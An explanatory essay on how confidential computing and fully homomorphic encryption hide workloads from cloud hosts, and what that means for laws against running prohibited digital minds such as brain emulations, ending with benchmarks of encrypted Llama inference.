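# Confidential Computing, Homomorphic Encryption and the Inspection of Servers for Prohibited Minds

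## What a host can normally see, and what the two technologies hide

Confidential computing and fully homomorphic encryption let people process data on someone else's computer without the owner being able to read it. In confidential computing, the processor hardware shields part of its memory from all other software on the machine, including the owner's. Fully homomorphic encryption uses mathematics that lets the computer calculate directly on encrypted data, which stays encrypted throughout. People who handle sensitive data, such as medical records, bank data or private messages, want these techniques.

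The same techniques would complicate hypothetical laws against running certain minds on a computer. Most discussion of such minds concerns brain emulations, programs that reproduce the working of a particular brain in enough detail to behave as it does. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, describes the aim as copying the function of biological nervous systems into software. Nobody has yet done this for a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether the result would feel anything. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. Sceptics reply that consciousness may depend on the physical makeup of neurons. If Bostrom and Shulman are right, a rented server could hold a conscious mind that is being harmed, so it matters a good deal who can inspect the server.

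### Who has access to a rented server

Much of the world's software runs on rented machines. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) distinguishes between the developer who writes the software, the host who owns or operates the hardware, the tenant who rents it to run the software, and the user who sends requests from a phone or browser. One party can fill several roles, as when a firm with its own server room is both host and tenant.

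A host usually gives a tenant a virtual machine rather than a whole physical one. The virtual machine looks to the tenant like a separate computer with its own operating system. The host divides its hardware into virtual machines with a program called the hypervisor. Because the hypervisor manages the memory of every virtual machine, it can also read that memory, and so can an administrator who controls it. The tenant's passwords don't prevent this, because they only control who can log in to the virtual machine, and the hypervisor runs underneath it.

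Someone with physical access to the machine has further options. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) lists extracting the contents of chilled memory chips, listening in on the connections between components, and plugging a hostile device into a port. The paper comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software firms.

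Cloud companies already use a lot of encryption. The Consortium distinguishes data at rest (in storage), in transit (crossing a network) and in use (being processed). Encryption now commonly protects data at rest and in transit. Data in use is harder to protect because an ordinary program cannot add two encrypted numbers. The server has to decrypt them first, and a readable copy stays in memory for as long as the work lasts.

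A brain scan in storage is just a file. If an emulation thinks or suffers, it presumably does so while running, which is when a conventional server holds it in readable form.

This gap stayed open for so long because readable data let providers redesign their servers without re-engineering the encryption each time. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that engineers could build computers "encrypted all the way down" but that in practice nobody did. But Google, Microsoft and Tencent, among others, now offer sealed virtual machines as a cloud product.

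Hosts normally read much less than they could. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud providers might help to regulate AI, reports that providers keep names, payment details and internet addresses; the hardware each customer asked for and the hours of use; and, for maintenance, power consumption and network traffic between machines. Some also log how busy each chip is. They do not collect customers' code and data, and they typically design their services so that they cannot retain or inspect either. The hypervisor is still capable of reading memory, but the provider's own rules and engineering keep it from doing so. The provider could remove those restraints if it changed its mind or a court ordered it to.

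A host can still learn something about a workload from routine records. In research that the study reviews, software trained on chip-level measurements distinguished between AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy, and other researchers got useful results from power draw alone. But the experimenters mostly ran the workloads themselves, in more controlled conditions than those of a commercial data centre, and a tenant can disguise a workload, though this slows it down. There are also no human emulations, so nobody can learn what pattern one would produce. For now, a host might be able to tell from such records that a customer is running something very large, but not whose mind it is or how the customer is treating it.

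### What the two technologies hide

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose memory the hardware shields from all other software, including the host's. Confidential computing means using TEEs to protect data while it is being processed. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists the hypervisor, the host's administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access among those a TEE can shut out, but it does not claim that TEEs will stop the most sophisticated physical attacks, such as probing a chip with an electron microscope. The usual form is now the confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, which tenants can adopt without rewriting their software. It can also conceal the program. The Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes encrypted software packages for tenants who want to keep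 a proprietary AI model from the host.

Remote attestation is a report, signed by the chip, that lets a distant party check what software a TEE has loaded. Without it, a host could advertise a sealed machine and supply an ordinary one. The Consortium's definition of confidential computing excludes sealed virtual machines that nobody verifies. The report only identifies the software, so someone still has to examine the code to determine whether it does anything objectionable.

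Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone compute on encrypted data without being able to read it. The tenant encrypts the data, the server computes on it in encrypted form, and the tenant decrypts the result. The decryption key never reaches the server, so the tenant's secrecy does not depend on the chip maker or the building's physical security. However, FHE is slower than computing on unencrypted data. Gloria Z finds broad agreement among researchers that TEEs are more practical for keeping AI conversations private.

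The two techniques leave the host with rather different views:

| What the host might want to see | Ordinary virtual machine | TEE | FHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant's data during processing | Readable | Hidden | Hidden |
| The tenant's program | Readable | Hidden, if the tenant takes extra steps | Normally readable |
| Customer identity, hours, power, network traffic | Visible | Visible | Visible |
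| Evidence of which program ran | Direct inspection | Remote attestation | None from the encryption itself |

Under FHE, a host that supplies the program knows exactly which operations its machine performs but cannot read the data they act on. If the program were a general brain simulator, the host would know that it was simulating a brain but not whose.

### What a law might forbid

A prohibited mind is a digital mind that the law forbids anyone to run. That could mean several things, and an inspector would need different evidence for each.

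Lawmakers might ban a kind of program. Chomanski (2022) reports in *Sims and Vulnerability* that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger favours an outright ban on research into artificial consciousness, because researchers could create suffering on an enormous scale without realising it. A narrower statute could forbid emulations of human brains, or only unlicensed ones. To prove a breach, an inspector has to establish what the program is, but not its history or how it has been treated. Enforcing a ban on conscious programs would require a test for consciousness, and Chomanski notes that researchers may be unable to tell when a created being becomes conscious. A ban on programs that simulate a scanned human brain would give the inspector something more definite to look for.

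Unauthorised copying is a different offence. With digital minds, Bostrom and Shulman write, software piracy "can be tantamount to kidnapping and human trafficking". The program itself may be legal, since the same emulation software could run a thousand people who consented and one who did not. The inspector has to identify the person in the data and then find out whether that person agreed to this copy, which requires evidence from outside the computer. Matching files against a register of known scans would catch a copy that had never been run, but after a minute of running, the emulation has new memories and its file no longer matches. If the law permits one running copy of a willing person, an illegal second copy may be bit-for-bit identical to it, so the only evidence of the crime would be the number of copies.

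A tenant might also torture an emulation that is a permitted program and runs with the consent of the person emulated. An inspector could not detect this from the code or the emulation's identity, and would need a record of the run itself, including what the tenant fed into the emulation and what states followed. The length of the rental is a poor guide to how serious the offence is if, as Bostrom and Shulman hold, subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would then live through almost six weeks in an hour. They also raise the possibility of "mind crime", in which an AI creates and abuses other minds within its own thoughts, perhaps without the tenant's knowledge.

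Existing law gives little reason to expect easy enforcement. Chomanski considers extending the US Animal Welfare Act to emulated animals, but notes that the Act excludes farm animals, rats and mice, and that some scholars find it poorly enforced. For humanlike emulations, Chomanski rejects both a lack of regulation and a total ban, partly because a ban could feed a black market. Chomanski then considers licences, monitoring and punishment, but questions whether officials would enforce the rules honestly. A licensing scheme would probably combine all the prohibitions above, covering approved software, named persons and minimum conditions. Remote attestation bears most directly on the software. It could help with consent or cruelty only if the approved software checked consent or recorded how emulations were treated.

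### Secure against whom?

The link between emulation and computer security is an old theme in this small literature. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether emulation could be catastrophic and which policies might make it safer. They think it would be safer for emulation to arrive early, while processors are slower and its effects would be more gradual. Much of the rest of their answer depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

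They worry most about the theft of processor time. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but more likely to destabilise world politics if it is easy to steal. Eckersley's later conversation with Open Philanthropy helps explain why. An emulation could make as many copies of itself as its resources allowed, all working towards a common goal, so a thousandfold increase in resources could become a thousandfold increase in capacity. Someone who stole processor time could therefore use it to run a workforce, rather than just getting free computation as a thief does today.

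Eckersley and Sandberg argue that making emulation technology open would make it safer if operators can keep the computers that run emulations secure. If computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, presumably because free software would let anyone who stole a brain scan run it. They lean tentatively towards the hopeful view, and so towards open science and open-source code.

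By this reasoning sealed hardware is desirable, and others have wanted it to protect the emulated person. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg observes that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation, or copy it without detection. Sandberg suggests protecting emulations through strict privacy, legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, and perhaps "encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant special purpose hardware". The AI researcher Paul Christiano shares this worry in *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), where he fears that someone else could obtain a digital person's code and run many copies in horrible conditions. Christiano proposes a cryptographic "home" that leaves the person in control of their surroundings even if someone else has the code.

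Bostrom and Shulman draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same vulnerability. They conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run a digital mind, including privately owned machines, because someone could create, imprison, mistreat or murder such a mind entirely inside a computer without anyone seeing. They suggest something like child protection services. The inspector could itself be a digital mind that has full access, reports whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of the visit to protect legitimate secrets. They concede that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

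It is difficult to satisfy both demands with one machine, because the technology that protects an emulated person from a cruel host also hides a cruel tenant from an honest host. Part of the trouble is that an emulated person is neither host nor tenant but part of the tenant's workload, unless the law lets emulations rent hardware for themselves. The Consortium states explicitly that confidential computing deals with threats from outside the workload. A tenant who torments an emulation does so from inside it, and the hardware protects that tenant's data exactly as it protects a hospital's.

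How much an honest host loses is debatable. Hosts do not routinely go through their customers' memory, so on most days the seal changes nothing. But the host can no longer look when there is a reason to, such as a complaint or a warrant. If the tenant owns the machine, there is no independent host, and the outsider is the inspector. Chomanski doubts that a secret emulation laboratory would stay secret for long, given the staff and resources it would need, and suggests that investigators might find one through its energy use. A sealed processor still draws power, so that kind of evidence would still be available.

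No one has built a system that proves a server is running no prohibited mind. Engineers designed the existing systems to protect things like chat messages and commercial AI models, so we can only infer how they would apply to minds. The first question about each system is what it hides (the data, the program or both). The second is whom it hides this from (the host, the other tenants, the chip's maker or the state). The third is what an innocent tenant could still prove, with the protection in place, to an inspector who had no reason to trust the tenant or the host.

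## A cloud memory scanner and the virtual machines it cannot read

Google already searches the memory of rented machines for unwanted programs. Its service, Virtual Machine Threat Detection, mostly looks for software that intruders have installed to mine cryptocurrency at a customer's expense. Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, which announced the service, cited a company report in which intruders had used 86% of compromised cloud machines for mining. An inspector looking for prohibited minds could use much the same method, but the method doesn't work on confidential virtual machines.

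### How the scanner works

Security products traditionally run a program inside each virtual machine, where malware can interfere with it. Google built its scanner into the hypervisor instead, so it reads each machine's memory from outside while the machine runs. The customer installs nothing and loses no processor time. Google Cloud scans each machine as soon as a customer creates it and every 30 minutes after that.

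To recognise mining software, the scanner computes hashes of the programs in memory (short fingerprints that are identical for identical data) and compares them with the hashes of known miners. It also searches for patterns such as the numerical constants that miners use in their calculations, which may remain after someone alters the program enough to change its hash. It can also use application names, each program's processor use, and the processor's performance counters (running tallies of hardware events).

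To detect rootkits, a kind of malware that hides in the core of the operating system, Google Cloud's scanner instead checks the core against hashes of an unmodified one and reports any mismatch.

Google does not look for emulations, but a host might adapt these methods to do so by collecting hashes of known emulation programs. This could work because the code, unlike the emulation's memories, mostly stays the same during a run. It would help enforce a ban on a kind of program, but not a rule about consent or cruelty, and it would miss new software until somebody added it to the list.

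Customers can also turn the scanner off. Google turns it on automatically for customers of its premium security service, but a tenant with something to hide would presumably disable it. A law that relied on the scanner would have to make its use compulsory.

Even then, the scanner would not cover confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud says it does not support them because cryptography protects their memory as it moves in and out of the processor. Peacock presents the same exclusion as a promise to customers that Google never processes memory from confidential machines. If Google withdrew that promise, the memory would still be encrypted.

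### How the processor shuts out the hypervisor

AMD and Intel both make processors that can encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. AMD's current technology for this is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), and Intel's is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions).

*Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains the AMD version. When a virtual machine boots, the processor gives it its own random key. An encryption engine on the chip, between the processor's cores and the separate memory chips, encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to memory and decrypts it when the virtual machine reads it back. The data are therefore readable inside the processor but not in the memory chips.

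If Google's scanner copied the contents of those chips, it would get ciphertext. Hashing the ciphertext wouldn't identify a mining program, because the same program looks different under every machine's key. But AMD warns that, under a given key, the same data at the same place in memory always produces the same ciphertext. A host that can see the ciphertext could therefore notice that a value had changed and then changed back, without knowing what the value was.

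Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. A hostile hypervisor could save an encrypted page of memory and put it back later, and the virtual machine would decrypt it normally and continue with out-of-date data. An emulation might lose part of its recent memory this way. AMD prevents this with a table that records each page's owner and its position in the virtual machine's memory. Once the hypervisor assigns a page to a virtual machine, the processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to it. The processor also checks the recorded position, so the hypervisor cannot swap one page for another.

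Intel gives more of the work to software. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes the TDX Module, a program written and signed by Intel that sits between the hypervisor and the sealed virtual machine. To create such a machine, the hypervisor chooses an unused key number, and the module has the processor generate a matching key, which the hypervisor never sees. The hypervisor also chooses which pages of memory to hand over, but the module takes control of them, and the virtual machine must accept them before using them.

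The processor then marks each 64-byte block of the sealed machine's memory as private. According to Intel (2026), a hypervisor that tries to read one of these blocks gets a fixed filler pattern instead of the ciphertext. Intel's hardware lets the hypervisor overwrite a private block, but this removes the mark. When the virtual machine next reads the block, the processor reports an error instead of supplying the false data. Some Intel processors also store a short authentication code with each block, which further protects against software that deliberately causes memory errors. Physical access to the server allows further attacks that neither company claims to stop completely.

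The hypervisor still decides which virtual machine runs and when, how much memory each one gets and which devices it can use. Cheng and colleagues stress that TDX cannot guarantee availability, since a host can interrupt a protected machine or deny it resources at any time. The host also carries the machine's traffic to disks and networks, usually through a shared area of memory that the hypervisor can read, so the tenant's software has to encrypt the traffic first.

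Sealing a virtual machine slows it only slightly. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports a loss of about 4% on a standard processor benchmark and 2% on two others. A tenant with an ordinary interest in privacy has little reason not to use a sealed machine, so a host could not infer much from a customer's request for one.

### From one graphics chip to a rack

An emulation would probably need more than a central processor. Large AI models run mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many similar calculations at once, and simulating billions of neurons seems to be similar work. A GPU has its own memory, which AMD's and Intel's encryption engines don't cover, so NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs, added a confidential mode, starting with the H100.

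Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how this mode operates, largely by intercepting the messages between an H100 and its software. The GPU must be attached to a confidential virtual machine. At startup, the two agree on secret keys. The virtual machine encrypts its data and puts it in memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the data, decrypts it and stores it in a protected part of its own memory. Results travel back the same way. A firewall on the GPU stops the host from reading the protected memory or most of the chip's control registers.

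To test the firewall, the researchers wrote a program that acted as a hostile host and tried to read the H100's entire control area, in about four million reads. With confidential mode off, almost 8% of the reads returned a value. With it on, 0.02% did, from 1,042 locations. NVIDIA has not published what all of those locations do, and the researchers asked it to explain them. They also found that the system encrypts the contents of certain commands to the GPU but leaves much of the accompanying information readable, so a host can follow the commands' progress. They reported these findings to NVIDIA.

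The H100 does not encrypt its own memory. It relies on the firewall to block software, and on the memory being hard to reach physically because it shares a package with the processor. Joining several H100s creates a larger gap in protection, because they exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 leaves this traffic unprotected. To keep it secret, tenants had to encrypt it and send it through the host machine, which is slower.

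NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, closed that gap by encrypting NVLink. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much the protection slows a server with eight B200s by running the same work with it on and off. Running a finished language model was about 1–3% slower with a well-configured system, and training a model was 10–13% slower. Poorly configured software lost 30–40% of its speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in good results, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

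Most of the overhead in training came from encrypting traffic between chips. This may matter for emulations, because neurons exchange signals and an emulation spread over many GPUs might have to send a lot of those signals between chips. Nobody has measured this because no such emulation exists yet.

Eight GPUs would almost certainly be too few to hold an emulation of a human brain. A brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. An emulation that stored one byte per synapse would need 100 terabytes of memory, or about 550 B200s, and a detailed one might need far more.

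NVIDIA now sells sealed systems nearer to that size. Its newest, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs and 36 central processors in a single rack, and NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the whole rack. VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale system to offer this, with encryption on every connection between the chips. In June 2026, Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* listed Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud, CoreWeave and eight other providers as adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reported that NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month by early December. Shipping figures do not measure how many customers turn on the confidential mode.

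A 100-terabyte emulation would still fill several of these racks, so it would also have to send data between them. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they describe as structurally harder to handle in confidential mode. Tech Edition reports that NVIDIA's networking software can encrypt this traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second. A determined tenant could therefore probably seal the whole emulation, though it might run much more slowly.

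### What the host still sees

The host of a sealed machine still has its routine records of the customer's identity, the chips and hours used, power consumption and network volume. Confidential mode barely changes the power readings. Asad and Grunseid found that it doesn't increase a GPU's energy use and sometimes lowers it slightly because the chip spends more time waiting for data.

The host can also observe when a virtual machine is busy and when data enter or leave it. Gu and colleagues found that the duration of some transfers on the H100 also revealed their approximate size.

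A host willing to attack its customer could learn more. AMD's list of threats, reproduced by the software directory Rust Digger, includes several that SEV-SNP was not designed to block. The hypervisor might track which pages of memory a virtual machine uses, or identify a workload from the processor's performance counters. Gloria Z cites the CounterSEVeillance attack, which used these counters to recover secrets from protected virtual machines.

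Google's scanner uses performance counters too, so one of its sources of evidence might still be available on some AMD machines despite the encryption. But Google Cloud excludes confidential machines from the service. A provider that sold privacy while collecting the same measurements an attacker would collect would also be hard to trust.

### Whether the host is responsible

A host that cannot look inside a machine may still have legal duties towards the people whose data are there. *Enclaves in the Clouds*, by Singh, Cobbe and colleagues, examines this question under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the cloud, the tenant is usually the controller and the host is usually the processor.

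Singh and colleagues conclude that a host keeps its legal duties even when the machine is sealed. Encrypted data about an identifiable person usually remain personal data, and storing them counts as processing. This applies even if the host has no key and doesn't know that the data concern a person. The host must still take suitable security measures. If it doesn't, it can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

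A scan of a living person's brain would surely be personal data. But the GDPR does not protect the dead, and some proposed scanning methods would destroy the brain. The emulation might then have no rights under the regulation unless a court recognised it as a person. The host's duties mainly concern keeping data secure, which a sealed machine does very well. The law gives the host no general duty to find out whether its customer is treating the emulation cruelly.

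One can reasonably argue that a host's ignorance should protect it from blame. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* compares a cloud provider to a landlord, who isn't supposed to go through a tenant's belongings. We don't normally blame landlords for crimes they had no reason to suspect. Singh and colleagues add that sealed machines could help a provider defend itself after a leak by showing that the data was protected on its side.

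Later European law takes a similar approach. The Digital Services Act of 2022 exempts hosting companies from liability for illegal material they store for customers, provided they don't know about it and act quickly once they do. It also rules out any general obligation to monitor what customers store. Legislators were thinking of things like illegal images and counterfeit goods, so it is unclear whether a court would treat a running mind as stored information. If it did, a host that had received no warning would have a strong defence.

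If somebody complains about a sealed machine, its host cannot check whether the complaint is true, as a landlord could by opening the door for the police. The host must either stop the machine, and perhaps cut off an innocent customer, or leave it running with a possible victim inside.

Shutting down the virtual machine could also harm the victim. The encryption key lasts only as long as the machine runs, so everything in its memory would become permanently unreadable. The emulation would lose everything since the tenant last saved a copy, or be lost entirely if there was no copy. It might be safer for the host to stop giving the machine processor time but leave the power on, which should preserve the encrypted memory while the police look for the tenant.

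The opposing view is that the host chose to sell machines it cannot inspect, since it designed the product, decides who can buy it and profits from the sale. Singh and colleagues observe that providers often charge extra for sealed machines, even though the machines also lower the providers' own legal risk and attract cautious customers. They add that a customer who asks for one is signalling that the work may need special care to protect its data. Lawmakers could attach other duties to the same signal, such as requiring hosts to verify the identity of anyone renting hundreds of sealed chips or to refuse customers who will not prove what software they are running.

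American law has a doctrine of wilful blindness that might apply to the worst hosts. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that it covers people who believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid learning it. A host that moved a particular customer onto sealed machines after hearing credible reports of torture might well meet that test, though selling sealed machines to hospitals and banks would not.

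On the whole, existing law seems to favour a host that has had no warning, and the argument from choice works better as a reason to change the law. A strict change would make hosts liable for anything that runs on their sealed machines. Since hosts can't check what is running, they would have to stop selling the machines or require tenants to prove what they run. Ending sales would take protection away from hospitals and from any emulated people who needed shelter from a hostile host. Requiring proof would depend on a reliable way for tenants to provide it.

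## A language model computing on text its server cannot read

A sealed virtual machine works on readable data inside the processor, so the tenant has to trust the chip. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) keeps the data encrypted even while the processor computes on it. Researchers have run language models with billions of parameters this way, though work that normally takes a fraction of a second can take minutes.

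Computer scientists Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested computing on encrypted data in 1978 but could not find a secure way to do it. Craig Gentry published the first convincing method in 2009. Gentry (2010) explains it with a story about a jeweller, Alice, who wants her workers to turn gold and diamonds into rings but fears that they will steal them. She puts the materials in a locked box with gloves built into its sides. The workers can assemble a ring inside the box, but only Alice can take it out.

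### A toy scheme

The easiest scheme to follow is the one that van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2009), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, built from ordinary whole numbers. It encrypts one bit, a 0 or a 1, at a time. The secret key is an odd number, p. To encrypt a bit m, the tenant picks two random whole numbers, a large q and a small r, and calculates:

ciphertext = p·q + 2r + m

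To decrypt, the tenant divides the ciphertext by p and keeps the remainder, a number from 0 to p − 1. This removes p·q and leaves 2r + m. Since 2r is even, an odd remainder means m was 1 and an even one means it was 0. Cryptographers call the small random part the noise.

Suppose p is 101. With q = 7 and r = 2, a 1 becomes 707 + 4 + 1 = 712. With q = 9 and r = 3, another 1 becomes 909 + 6 + 1 = 916. The server receives 712 and 916 but not the key, and can calculate with them as follows:

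| Server's calculation | Result | Remainder after division by 101 | Decrypted bit | Correct bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 712 + 916 | 1,628 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 712 × 916 | 652,192 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| 712 × 916 × 712 | 464,360,704 | 74 | 0 | 1 |

The first answer is right because single bits wrap around, so 1 + 1 gives 0. Engineers can build any digital circuit by adding and multiplying bits, given the constant 1.

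The scheme works because the remainders follow the same arithmetic as the ciphertexts. The two ciphertexts leave remainders of 5 and 7, so their sum leaves 12 and their product leaves 35. The third calculation fails because 35 × 5 is 175, which is larger than the key, 101. Dividing by the key therefore leaves 74, an even number, so the tenant reads a 0 instead of the correct 1 and gets no warning of the error.

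A larger key leaves more room for noise, but multiplying two ciphertexts whose noise has the same number of digits roughly doubles that number. Any given key therefore allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row.

The noise also protects the key. Without it, every encrypted 0 would be an exact multiple of p, and anyone with two of them could easily calculate their greatest common divisor. With noise, an attacker has only near-multiples, and van Dijk and colleagues base the scheme's security on the difficulty of finding a common divisor from those. The numbers have to be enormous. In proportions that the researchers suggest, encrypting a single bit with a 100-bit key would take about ten bits of noise and a q of about a million bits.

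### Bootstrapping

Decrypting a ciphertext and encrypting it again would clear the noise, but the server doesn't have the key. Gentry's solution, bootstrapping, lets the server decrypt without seeing the key or the message.

The tenant gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key. Decryption is a calculation on a ciphertext and a key, so the server can carry it out with homomorphic operations, using the encrypted key in place of the real one. Because the key is encrypted, the result is a new ciphertext of the same message rather than the readable text. The new ciphertext contains only the noise from the decryption calculation, and the noise that had built up before is gone.

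In the jewellery story, the gloves stiffen after a minute of use. Alice hands out several boxes and leaves the key to the first inside the second. When the first pair of gloves stiffens, a worker puts the first box inside the second, unlocks it there and continues with fresh gloves.

If the server in the toy example could bring the noise of 35 back down to about 5, the next multiplication would leave noise of 25 and the tenant would correctly read a 1. A key of 101 is much too small for this, because decryption takes many multiplications. Bootstrapping only works if a scheme can run its own decryption with room for at least one more operation. Gentry had to simplify decryption before his scheme could do this, and van Dijk and colleagues used the same technique.

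A server that can bootstrap can calculate for as long as its owner likes while the tenant is offline.

### Encrypting approximate numbers

Neural networks multiply huge quantities of fractions, and encrypting these bit by bit would be very wasteful. Most encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, named after Jung Hee Cheon, Andrey Kim, Miran Kim and Yongsoo Song, who published it in 2017. It allows small errors in the answer, like the rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic.

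CKKS turns a fraction into a whole number by multiplying it by a scaling factor. With a factor of 1,000, it would store 1.5 as 1,500 and 2.25 as 2,250. The product of the stored numbers is 3,375,000, which is 1,000 times too large, so the server divides it by 1,000 and gets 3,375, which represents 3.375. If noise changes this to 3,376, the tenant reads 3.376, but an error of that size usually has little effect on a neural network's output.

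The ciphertexts are pairs of polynomials, typically with 65,536 coefficients each. To encrypt a message m with a secret key s, the tenant chooses a random polynomial a and a small error e, and sends the pair (a, −a·s + m + e). All the coefficients are remainders after division by a large number called the modulus. Someone who knows s can multiply the first polynomial by s and add the second, which cancels the a·s terms and leaves m + e. To anyone without s, both polynomials look random.

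One ciphertext can hold tens of thousands of numbers, and the server can add or multiply all of them at once. It can also rotate them, which moves each number to a different position so that it can be added to or multiplied by a different number. A CKKS program can use only additions, multiplications and rotations.

Every division by the scaling factor also shrinks the modulus. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes this as a budget of levels, with each multiplication using up one. When the budget runs out, the server has to bootstrap, which in CKKS restores the modulus but adds a little error rather than removing any. Lim and colleagues write that bootstrapping is often the slowest part of running an encrypted language model.

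### An encrypted Llama

*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, January 2026) describes a CKKS version of Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This system accepts up to 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128, so the server can read the rest.

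In slides from March, Park and colleagues illustrate this with a user looking for a tea shop in Taipei. The user first discusses preferences with the model and gets suggestions, all unencrypted. Encryption starts only when the user types a street and the hours they will be there. The host therefore knows that the user wants tea in Taipei but not where the user will be. Park and colleagues say that encrypting everything is impractical.

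The server also holds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in readable form. This saves a lot of computation, because multiplying an encrypted number by a readable one takes much less than multiplying two encrypted ones.

The server processes the readable tokens first, at normal speed, and keeps the intermediate results that later tokens will need. The encrypted tokens then pass through the model's 32 layers. In each layer, an attention step compares every token with the ones before it, and a second step transforms each token separately. If either token in a comparison is encrypted, the result is encrypted too, so the readable text still adds to the encrypted work. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel, and with a full prompt each head makes about half a million such comparisons. Park and colleagues arranged the attention step so that it needs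 hardly any bootstrapping.

Some steps in the model are harder to express as additions and multiplications. Softmax, for example, turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to 1. Normally a computer would raise the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divide by the total, but CKKS can do neither. The encrypted version first shifts the scores to zero or below and multiplies them by a quarter. It then estimates the exponential with a polynomial whose highest power is 15, and squares the results twice to undo the multiplication by a quarter. Each squaring also includes a correction to make the weights add up to 1. This correction requires one over a square root, which Park and colleagues estimate with another polynomial, whose highest power is 128.

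These polynomials are accurate only within a chosen range and can be very inaccurate outside it. A wider range needs a longer and slower polynomial. Llama occasionally produces very large values. In one kind of step, the largest input was about 2,244, while most were far smaller. Park and colleagues found that putting a few fixed tokens in front of the prompt reduced this maximum to 7.65. They also rotate the model's internal lists of numbers to spread out large values, which might turn (0, 0, 0, 8) into (4, 4, 4, 4). They adjust the weights to match, so the model's output stays the same.

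They tested how the errors of encryption affect quality by simulating them in an unencrypted model. With 12 bits of precision, Llama predicted text as well as it did with the usual 16-bit numbers. The test covers typical text, so an unusual prompt might still push a value out of range, and the server would have no direct way to notice because it can't read the value.

Park and colleagues estimate that eight RTX 4090 graphics cards, which NVIDIA sells mainly for games, would take 85 seconds to process the prompt and 33 seconds to generate each token after that. A hundred-word answer would take more than an hour. The researchers timed one layer, at 2.66 seconds for the prompt and 1.03 seconds for a generated token, and multiplied by 32. They left out the final step, in which the model chooses its next token.

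The March slides give much better figures of 15 seconds to the first token and 1 second between tokens, on eight newer RTX 5090s. The second figure deserves some caution because it is a 33-fold improvement in two months and almost exactly matches the January paper's time for a single layer. The slides do not break that time down.

### Generating text while the user is offline

Other groups have since encrypted an entire short prompt. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B in sequence on a single H100 and measured the time for the full run. They also published their code. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) presented software that calculates how to divide an encrypted model among several GPUs. Using eight RTX PRO 6000s instead of one made Llama-3-8B only about four times as fast, because the chips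 spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

The times for both systems cover processing a prompt but not writing a reply. To write a reply, a model has to choose a token, add it to the text and run again. If the server can't choose the token under encryption, the user's computer has to decrypt the model's output, pick a token and send it back encrypted, for every token in the reply. In their tutorial, Lim and colleagues still listed generating text without this back-and-forth as an open problem.

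*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (October 2026) offers a solution called AR-HE, which runs the entire loop on the server while the user is offline. The server has to find the largest of about 50,000 encrypted scores without seeing any of them, then look up the matching token without learning which one it is. With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, the researchers reduced the number of bootstraps for each token from 11,751 to 1,072, and the time from 4,715 seconds to 544. For Llama-3-8B with only 32 tokens of text, they predict about 26 minutes of bootstrapping per token. They also compared the encrypted model with the ordinary one at every step, and the two sometimes chose different tokens.

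| System | Model | What is encrypted | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, January | Llama-2-7B | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s for the prompt, then 33 s per token (estimates) |
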